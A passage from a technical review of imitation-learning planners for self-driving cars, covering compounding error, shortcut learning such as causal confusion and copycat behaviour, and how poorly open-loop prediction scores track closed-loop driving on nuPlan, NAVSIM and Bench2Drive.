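In this toy example the deviation grows if nobody acts. The full construction uses more dimensions and is harder to dismiss, because there the system settles down by itself and it is the imitator's reactions that make it unstable. The theorem applies to "simple" imitators, which respond smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. If $\epsilon_n$ is the error that a learner can achieve on the expert's data, such an imitator's excess cost is, for some problem in the family, at least

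$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ \text{cap}\right\}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the cap depends on how smooth the imitator is. At 300 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 2.3 million. No training method avoids this so long as it uses only the expert's data and produces a simple imitator.

If the system isn't stable by itself, the factor becomes $2^T$ for any imitator, including one that remembers the past. For 300 steps, the proof requires a state with at least 52 dimensions. Thirteen road users are enough to reach 52, since each has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates.

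Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on the stable system from their proof. As training went on, the networks' error on held-out expert data fell, but their error when they controlled the system themselves rose. Random actions did better than every learned imitator because the system damped the effects of those actions.

These are worst cases, and they don't establish that driving is one of them. The proofs also depend on the learner not knowing how the world responds. Engineers know very well how a car responds to its steering wheel, but they are much less certain how the driver in the next lane will respond. The recordings in these constructions are also unusually uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's data are spread densely enough around the normal path, plain behaviour cloning of a smooth, stable expert avoids exponential error growth, with a bound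 proportional to $T$.

### Acting in chunks and adding noise

In action chunking, a common technique in robotics, a model predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before it takes in a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking can remove the dependence on $T$ completely. The system must be stable without feedback, so that small errors die away under a fixed sequence of actions. The model's policy must also be stable in its own implied picture of how the world responds, even if that picture is inaccurate. Since the model can't react to its own errors within a chunk, they have time to fade before it can make them worse.

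The minimum chunk length is $1/\log(1/\rho)$ steps times the logarithm of a quantity that depends on how sensitive the system and the policy are, where $\rho$ is the fraction of an error that remains after each step. If errors halve at every step, the first factor is 1.4 steps. If they shrink by only 2% per step, the first factor is about 50 steps, or 5 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres.

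To get this guarantee, a model must carry out a long sequence of actions, not just predict one. In a robot simulation where an arm hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that success depended much more on how many actions the robot executed before looking again than on how many it predicted. The planner that Baniodeh and colleagues tested replans every tenth of a second, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, even though it predicts long sequences. Frequent replanning is useful because a pedestrian may step out partway through a sequence.

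Whether a car meets the stability condition depends on what the model outputs. If the model outputs a steering angle, a car that points slightly the wrong way keeps drifting while the wheel is held at that angle. If the model outputs a path and a separate controller follows it, small deviations from the path can shrink. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about robot arms that receive target positions. In a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

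When the system isn't stable without feedback, the training data have to change. Zhang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the expert's actions in some recordings while storing the actions the expert intended, so the recordings show how the expert recovers. The noise also pushes the system furthest in the directions where it magnifies errors most, so those directions get the most training data. With half the drives noisy and half clean, the imitator's squared error grows at most linearly with $T$, provided the system and policies are smooth and the expert's own driving is stable. The clean half is necessary because the noisy drives wander from the normal path.

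In simulated robots, this approach did about as well as DAgger without anyone labeling the learner's mistakes. Randomly jerking the steering wheel is less acceptable on a public road than in simulation. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues used shifted camera views for a similar purpose, which didn't require anyone to drive badly.

### Which case does tokenised driving resemble?

Motion tokens are discrete, so the log-loss analysis can apply to the sequence of tokens, but the tokens represent movements in continuous space. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that dividing continuous actions into bins leaves a rounding error, and that their results imply this error can grow exponentially. Their theorem about simple imitators doesn't strictly cover token models, which use the history and are more random in some situations than in others. The theorem about unstable systems also applies to models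 with these features.

MotionLM's vocabulary doesn't damp errors either. Each token stores a change in displacement, so a wrong token changes the car's speed until a later one corrects it. Suppose the model chooses one bin too far forward at the first step and then matches the human driver's remaining 15 tokens. The error grows linearly, by 28 centimetres every half second, and the car is 4.5 metres too far ahead after 8 seconds.

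Human drivers constantly wander slightly in their lanes and adjust their speed, so recordings contain many small corrections. Within the range of those corrections, a well-trained token model probably behaves like the top row of the table, with errors that settle at some limit. Beyond it, the model has few corrections to copy, and errors may persist or grow. The range will differ between models. The comma.ai model trained on recordings alone usually failed to recover from small offsets, so its range seems to have been narrow. Even a stable error can be unsafe. Half a metre is acceptable on an empty road, but it halves the space for a cyclist whom the recorded driver would have passed at one metre.

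### A small average can hide a crash

All of these theorems bound an average penalty, and the average can be small even if rare disasters happen. If a crash has a penalty of 1 and everything else has a penalty of 0, an average of 0.001 per drive allows one crash in every 1,000 drives. If each drive lasts 30 seconds, that is one crash per 8 hours and 20 minutes of driving.

An average distance from the expert's path is even less informative. Zhang and colleagues add up the squared deviation at each step and cap it at 1, so that rare runaway drives can't dominate. If we measure position in metres and ignore differences in the actions, a planner that is always 1 centimetre off the expert's path accumulates $300\times0.01^2=0.03$ per drive. If it also swerves 30 centimetres into a cyclist for one second in every 10,000 drives, that adds $10\times0.3^2=0.9$ to that drive's total, but only 0.00009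 to the average. The harmless 1-centimetre offset adds over 300 times as much to the average as the swerve does, even though the planner hits a cyclist about every 83 hours of driving.

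## How can a model predict well for the wrong reasons?

The bounds in the previous section depend on the model's error rate, but a low error rate can be misleading. Many things in a recording accompany a driver's decision without causing it, and a model can predict the decision from any of them. These predictions stay accurate while a human is driving but may fail as soon as the model takes over, before errors have had time to build up.

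### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares two networks that learn to drive from the same images. The first sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second sees the images with the dashboard covered. The first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it reaches a low loss without learning to brake for pedestrians. When it drives by itself, it brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes, so it never starts braking. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it has to predict braking from the road.

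Causal confusion means treating something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. For example, a model may learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, though the light comes on because the driver is braking. Driving is prone to this error because each action shows up in the next observation, and drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem, since the light predicts braking there too.

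De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the video games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, if they ever did. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower held-out loss but scored worse.

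The clue in these tests was planted, but the paper also reproduces another team's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the clue was the car's own past path. The model given this history was better at predicting driving it had not been trained on, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834, against 0.989 for the model without it. But it drove worse, with 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, by ±5.72 and ±2.55, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

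To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs. They then compared subsets by letting the network act, or by asking an expert about the situations where the subsets disagreed most. Both methods need information that isn't in the original recordings.

### Repeating the last action

A model can predict well by relying on past motion, just as it can by relying on the dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when the light turns green. Suppose the car waits for 30 seconds and then drives for 30, and the driver chooses between brake and throttle every half second. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong at only one of the 120 steps, when the driver switches from brake to throttle.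 But if the rule controls the car, it keeps repeating its own braking and the car never moves off.

The copycat problem can arise when successive actions are strongly correlated and the input reveals the previous action, as two consecutive camera frames may. Wen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well a second network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 38 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert. Imitators tended to earn less reward the more predictable they were relative to their experts, although this correlation rests on only six tasks. In the simulated cheetah task, some imitators never started moving.

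Wen and colleagues point out that a longer history improves the likelihood of held-out demonstrations even when it makes the model behave worse. This therefore isn't ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training data but badly on new recordings.

In MotionLM's vocabulary, the copycat action is the "no change" token. For a stationary car, it means staying put.

### The car that stays stopped

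*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) found this failure in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and called it the inertia problem. The model received one camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "turn left". It needed the speed to judge whether to accelerate or brake. But in the training recordings, a stopped car nearly always stayed stopped in the next step, so the model learned to associate low speed with not accelerating.

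A program with full access to the simulator's state produced the demonstrations by driving for 100 hours in one town. The team trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of this driving and tested them on 25 routes at each of three traffic densities. They counted a route as a failure if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. They attributed a failure to the inertia problem if the car had stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds.

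These failures became more common with more training data. On empty streets in an unfamiliar town and weather, the model trained on 10 hours of data completed 91% of its routes and ran out of time on 4%, while the model trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%.

That comparison probably overstates the effect. In the same town with familiar weather, time-outs fell from 13% to 8% with the larger dataset. Results also varied greatly when the team retrained the same model from a different random starting point. But inertia failures still rose with more data when averaged over four training runs. Codevilla and colleagues suggest that as the dataset grew, repetition increased faster than variety.

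Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem, because it encouraged the network to use visual signs such as traffic lights and free space. This raised the success rate on empty streets in the unfamiliar town and weather from 66% to 90%, though some cars still stopped and never restarted.

### Planning on nuScenes without cameras

By 2023, many researchers were ranking camera-based planners by their open-loop results on nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Two prominent planners, UniAD and VAD, detect other road users and map the road before they plan.

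In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called AD-MLP without camera or laser data. Its 21 inputs were the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average displacement error over the next three seconds was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819.

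Some of AD-MLP's inputs made prediction easier. The command came from the recorded future and was "left" if the human driver moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. Other planners received the same kind of command, and without it AD-MLP's error rose only to 0.35 metres. Because the past positions also came from a human driver, Li, Yu and colleagues removed them in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. They then scored all the planners with the same code.

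| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion given to the planning module | Displacement error | Collisions | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

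Always continuing straight gave a lower displacement error than either camera system did when its planning module had no motion data. This is partly because 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving.

Li and colleagues also fed blank images to the version of VAD that used the car's motion for planning. Its score for detecting objects fell to zero, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed in its input instead, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Any planner would do badly with a false speed, so the result with blank images is better evidence of a shortcut.

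These experiments showed that a planner could have a very low displacement error on nuScenes while making little use of its cameras. The cameras still made some difference. With blank images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the share of its paths that crossed the road edge rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. All the tests were open-loop, so they didn't show that the small network could drive, and Zhai and colleagues themselves called it an "impractical toy".

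Better perception could even worsen the prediction score. When Li and colleagues also trained their simple camera planner to map the road, its displacement error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, while road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. Collisions on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but the average collision rate rose because turns made up only about 13% of the test data.

### Rare decisions and a lopsided penalty

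The training loss is also an average, and rare decisions add little to it, as in the earlier example of emergency braking. This can affect which of two models has the lower loss. The table compares the probability that two imaginary models give to the recorded token in an invented set of 100,000 half-second steps, or about 14 hours of driving. The driver starts to give way at 200 of these steps.

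| | At the 200 yielding steps | At the other 99,800 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.02 | 0.91 | 782 + 9,412 ≈ 10,200 |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.90 | 102 + 10,515 ≈ 10,600 |

The first model almost never predicts that the driver will yield, but it has the lower loss because its advantage of one percentage point on ordinary steps outweighs its failure on the steps where the driver yields.

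A model with enough capacity and data can learn these rare decisions as well as the common ones, and its loss is then lower than either total in the table. But a shortcut such as repeating the last action removes most of the loss early in training. Noticing the cyclist or the traffic light then reduces the loss only slightly, and a model with limited capacity or data may never learn to do it. One remedy is to weight the training examples differently. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, halved the weight of examples where the predicted and recorded positions already fell in the same half-metre cell.

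The loss also treats two kinds of mistake very differently. Write $h(a)$ for the probability that human drivers take action $a$ in some situation, and $p_\theta(a)$ for the model's probability. With plenty of data, the average loss in that situation is

$$-\sum_a h(a)\log p_\theta(a)=-\sum_a h(a)\log h(a)+\sum_a h(a)\log\frac{h(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second grows without limit as the probability the model gives to something people do approaches zero. An action that people never take has $h(a)=0$ and drops out of the sum, so giving it probability raises the loss only by taking probability away from other actions. Statisticians call such an objective mass-covering, because it pushes the model to give probability to everything in the data, even if some also goes to actions outside the data.

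Here is another invented case, in which somebody is standing in the lane ahead.

| | Brake | Steer around | Drive on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.33 (the minimum) |
| Model that nearly always brakes | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Model that sometimes drives on | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.43 |

When used as a planner, the model that nearly always brakes is safe, while the other would hit the person one time in ten if it sampled its actions. The dangerous model has the lower loss because its predictions cover both choices that human drivers make.

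If a model gives a share $\eta$ of its probability to actions that people never take and divides the rest correctly, its loss rises by $-\log(1-\eta)$. For $\eta=0.001$, the increase is about 0.001 per step, which is easy to overlook. Yet about a quarter of 30-second drives would contain at least one such action, as in the earlier calculation. A planner can reduce this risk by avoiding unusual samples, as Waymo's does. Penalising inhuman actions directly during training would require knowing how likely people are to take the actions that the model proposes, and recordings show only what people did.

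### When the expert knows more than the learner

A model may also rely on poor clues because its input doesn't contain the real reason for an action. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LEAD* using CARLA, where the usual expert is a program that knows the exact position and speed of everything nearby. The expert may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or pass close to a car because it knows precisely how that car is moving. A model learning from camera images can't see the pedestrian or measure the car's motion as precisely.

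The team changed the expert so that it ignored road users and traffic lights outside the learner's view, slowed down at night and in heavy rain, and braked near visible hazards even if it predicted no collision. They then trained the same learner on the same amount of driving from each expert. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On routes of about 2 kilometres, the learner's score rose from 22.5 with the original expert to 34.1 with the changed one, although the two experts drove equally well by the same measure. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

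The learner also had a shortcut for steering. It received a single target point on its route, and in the recordings the car nearly always moved towards that point. When the point lay in the next lane, the learner swerved towards it and ignored the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues changed the network so that it combined the target with the rest of the scene earlier, which raised the score on the longer routes to 40.7. Also giving it the previous and next points raised the score to 42.1. But the car now strayed from its route more often, because heading for the target had also brought it back to the route after it drifted.

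With more data, a larger image network and more sensors, the learner scored 62 on these routes, compared with 73 for the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding error and other limits of behaviour cloning. They leave open whether the same changes would help a model that learns from people, whose reasons for their driving decisions may also be missing from the recordings.

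Researchers disagree about what to change. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to architectures that give the planning module direct access to the car's motion, while Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, call for richer and less biased datasets. An older remedy is to hide the car's past positions in some training examples, as ChauffeurNet's developers did for half of theirs, according to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). ChauffeurNet is one of the early planners mentioned above. The results from LEAD support changing both the data and the architecture.

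### Have longer histories and larger models helped?

Recent tests of longer histories come mostly from robotics. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) says that longer histories often reduce performance substantially and encourage copycat behaviour. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), however, reports that simply extending the history often doesn't fail badly, especially with the right architecture, and that more data greatly reduces the problem. In *WorldToken* (2026), robot models trained with ten past observations had lower prediction error than those trained with five, but succeeded less often. The error comparison is imperfect because the samples were cut differently for each history length.

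The Waymo models that Baniodeh and colleagues tested also use a history, yet larger ones did better in simulation. So using a history doesn't necessarily make a planner fail, and scale may help. But an overall failure rate doesn't show which inputs a model relies on.

Newer driving models built on language models still rely heavily on the car's own motion. In *OpenDriveVLA* (2025), one such model had an average error of 0.77 metres on nuScenes without images, compared with 1.34 metres with images but without the car's current state.

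In the most detailed test, *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Removing the car's past motion from the model's input changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For sideways movement, the cameras mattered much more.

The team then placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in simulation, and 58.1% of the planned paths ran into them. A simple classifier could detect the obstacles almost perfectly from the model's internal image data, so the model had not missed them. The model's written reasoning also had little effect on the planned path. When the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

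The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. In 24 scenes where a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake, it slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13. The model was capable of braking. When the researchers gave its path generator the exact position of the obstacle and steered the output away from it, these collisions disappeared without retraining.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) supports the finding about reasoning. It gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons to brake, turn or accelerate in the same scene, and the model's paths stayed nearly identical. Images can still affect how such models drive, however. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) altered the images given to a different model, which has 3 billion parameters. Some changes had little effect and others strongly affected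 safety, and the pattern differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in training data and design. Ordinary recordings are also unlikely to reveal the failure. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object near the car's path, only 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's paths touched the object. Most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car didn't need to brake for them. Cercola and colleagues note that recordings rarely show a moving car that must brake for a stationary obstacle in its lane, because human drivers usually avoid that situation.

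## Do better prediction scores mean better driving?

The previous section described shortcuts in particular models, often found with tests designed to expose them. To find out whether accurate predictors usually drive well, researchers have compared how the same planners rank in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between planner $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ planners, then

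$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

### Learned planners and simple rules on nuPlan

In 2023, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The open-loop score combines errors in position and heading over the next eight seconds, and a scenario scores zero if the error is too large. The closed-loop score combines progress, time to collision, comfort and speed-limit compliance, and usually drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100 (best).

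| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, log replay | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned, without the car's own motion as input | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned, from the route and the car's own motion only | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
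| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed plus a learned correction | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Hybrid's designers built it to do well on both tests. Among the other six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score in reactive traffic is −0.77, so planners that forecast the human's path more accurately tended to drive worse.

IDM is the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that nuPlan also uses for reactive traffic. It was already more than twenty years old, and it sets the car's acceleration to

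$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ a safety margin and $a$ the acceleration limit. The exponent $\delta$ controls how the acceleration tails off near the target speed. When the distance shrinks to the safety margin, the last term reaches 1 and the car can no longer speed up. The formula therefore keeps a gap by design, but nothing in it refers to what a human would do. In one scenario IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which gave it a low open-loop score, but it stayed on the road throughout. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly and then, as its own small errors accumulated, drove off the road.

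PDM-Closed builds on the same formula. It creates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane, and assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction. It simulates four seconds of each candidate and chooses the one with the highest score. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so part of its lead comes from optimising what the benchmark measures. IDM still beat PlanCNN, the best learned planner, by three to five points without this advantage.

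PDM-Hybrid shows more directly that the open-loop score can rise without the driving improving. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each planned path. PDM-Hybrid keeps those two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and uses a small trained network to move the rest closer to the human's. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When the network also adjusted the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58.

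The official nuPlan competition that year ranked entries by the average of the three scores. Urban Driver averaged 75 and IDM 59, even though IDM did better in both closed-loop tests.

These closed-loop scores also have flaws. The recorded human path scores only 80 in reactive traffic, partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifts away from it. The rule-based planners had perfect maps and knowledge of nearby objects, and PDM-Closed never changes lanes. The learned planners date from 2021 to 2023, so their scores are little evidence of how today's learned planners compare with rules. But the PDM-Hybrid result doesn't depend on the quality of the other planners, and it shows that a planner can forecast the human's path better without driving any differently.

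### When a forecast changes the traffic

A forecasting model can affect other road users through the planner. If it wrongly predicts that a cyclist will swerve, the planner brakes, and the driver behind has to brake too. A recording doesn't show this reaction, because the forecast played no part in the original drive.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures displacement error in two ways. Static error compares forecasts with a fixed set of recordings. Dynamic error compares them with what happens in an interactive simulator while a planner uses those forecasts to drive.

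The team tested eight forecasting models with two planners, running 50 scenarios for each combination. They trained the learned models on data from the simulator, so a difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain the results. They weighted safety, speed and smoothness equally when measuring driving performance. Because one of the planners rarely crashed, they counted any approach within one metre as unsafe.

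Static error had no significant link with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, models with larger errors tended to drive better. Dynamic error predicted driving performance much better. Tran and colleagues calculate that switching to it removes 77.0% of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance for the simple planner and 70.3% for the sophisticated one.

Those percentages are easy to misread as shares of a whole. By the same calculation, scoring the best of several forecasts instead of a single one removes 70% of the mismatch for the simple planner, and the two figures add up to more than 100%. For the sophisticated planner, the correlation between dynamic error and driving performance works out to only about −0.5, which could easily arise by chance with eight models. A planner that drives smoothly may also make the people around it easier to predict,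 so a low dynamic error may partly result from good driving. Measuring dynamic error also requires a closed-loop simulation, where one could measure the driving directly.

Computing time also affected driving performance. When the simulator ran in real time with the sophisticated planner, the best forecasting model assumed everyone would keep a constant velocity. It took 1 millisecond and reached a driving performance of 0.753, while the neural networks took 10 to 24 milliseconds and reached 0.616 to 0.649. When the team slowed the simulation to about a thirtieth of real time, the networks scored 0.733 to 0.766, close to the constant-velocity model's 0.761.

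Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the exercise with newer forecasting models and 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. Their single-forecast planner relies on each road user's most probable future, while their contingency planner prepares for several futures and delays choosing between them. The table gives the number of scenes with an at-fault collision and, in brackets, the average nuPlan score, from 0 to 1. The forecast error is for the best of six attempts on the datasets used for training.

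| Source of forecasts | Parameters | Forecast error | Single-forecast planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | – | 0 m | 6 (0.746) | 1 (0.881) |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.60 m | 6 (0.697) | 4 (0.818) |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.64 m | 8 (0.697) | 1 (0.850) |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.50 m | 7 (0.654) | 3 (0.837) |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.53 m | 5 (0.693) | 2 (0.836) |
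| Autobot | 1.5 million | 0.60 m | 7 (0.585) | 4 (0.790) |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 million | 1.20 m | 7 (0.580) | 2 (0.805) |
| Simple kinematics | – | over 2 m | 9 (0.697) | 2 (0.748) |

The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so the perfect forecasts matched exactly what they did. The single-forecast planner still caused a collision in 6 of the 50 scenes, while the contingency planner, using the same forecasts, caused a collision in only 1. In these scenes, changing the planner helped more than any improvement in forecasting could have.

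With 50 scenes, a difference of two or three collisions may be luck. Still, halving the width and depth of MTR, or the width of Wayformer, did not measurably worsen driving quality. Models with the same average score can also have different numbers of collisions. With the single-forecast planner, MTR, MTR-Mini and simple kinematics all scored 0.697 but had 6, 8 and 9 collisions, respectively.

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the single-forecast planner performs worse when forecasts jump between possibilities from one moment to the next, as Autobot's did. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between this kind of inconsistency and driving performance, so its importance may depend on the planner.

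### Can a better open-loop score predict driving?

Displacement error may simply be a poor open-loop score. NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, asks a planner for a single four-second path and simulates the car following it, while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The car never reaches a situation in which the planner has to respond to its own earlier choices, but the score measures collisions and progress instead of distance from the human's path:

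$$\text{NAVSIM score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and DAC for "drivable area compliance", so a path that causes a crash with another road user or leaves the road scores zero. TTC is the time-to-collision check, C is comfort and EP is the car's progress. A path that makes 60% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 12, or 0.83.

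Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where the traffic reacts to the car. Its driving score combines safety and route completion in one number. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, then averages the results over the routes. A planner that completes a route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. It would get the same score if it drove faultlessly for 42% of the route and then stopped for good.

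Wang and colleagues (2026) collected published results from both benchmarks. They first looked at displacement error for seven planners that another paper had tested in CARLA under a stricter scoring protocol.

| Planner | Displacement error | Driving score | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 16 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 9 |
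| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 36 |

With both columns ranked from smallest to largest, a reliable error measure would give a correlation close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, but the squared rank differences in their table add up to 64, which gives $\rho=1-384/336=-0.14$. Their conclusion still holds, since neither value is distinguishable from zero with seven planners. Even the −0.14 depends on TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, meaning that planners with larger errors tend to drive better.

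The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across the eight planners that had complete results on both benchmarks. In the paper, the correlations for individual parts of the NAVSIM score were 0.83 for progress and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All three correlations agree with the published data.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Progress part | Collision part | Driving score |
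|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

With only eight planners, the correlations are very uncertain. Rough 95% confidence intervals are about 0.55 to 0.98 for the NAVSIM score and −0.4 to 0.9 for its collision part, so the data can't establish that progress is a better guide than collisions. Without UniAD, the oldest and weakest planner, the correlation for the NAVSIM score is still 0.86, but the correlation for collisions falls to 0.16.

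The collision part can barely distinguish the planners, because all eight avoid at-fault collisions in roughly 98 or 99% of NAVSIM's scenes. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only the road-edge and progress parts gives the same correlation of 0.90. So NAVSIM can predict a planner's rank on Bench2Drive without any information about collisions. The correlation is useful for predicting the driving score but is weak evidence about safety.

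SafeDrive is the clearest exception, with the best collision record on NAVSIM but fifth place on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive can penalise. But they also say that the protocol behind these eight scores measures slow driving separately, as efficiency, and allows more time. A penalty for slow driving therefore can't explain the result, though caution may still have hurt SafeDrive in other ways, such as by leaving it stuck in traffic.

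The eight planners also differ in their sensors, image networks and training data. Driving scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, which is more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. The study could include only planners whose developers had published results on both benchmarks, and developers may be less likely to publish poor results.

Newer work is less encouraging. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests of safety-critical events in which strong open-loop results did not lead to strong closed-loop results. NAVSIM's second version adds camera views from positions near the human's path, but *LaWanle* notes that the benchmark renders them in advance, so a planner never receives a view resulting from its own plan. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also found a large gap between offline and closed-loop results in photorealistic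 simulators. It studied diffusion and flow-matching planners, which now dominate the field and generate a path by gradually refining random noise.

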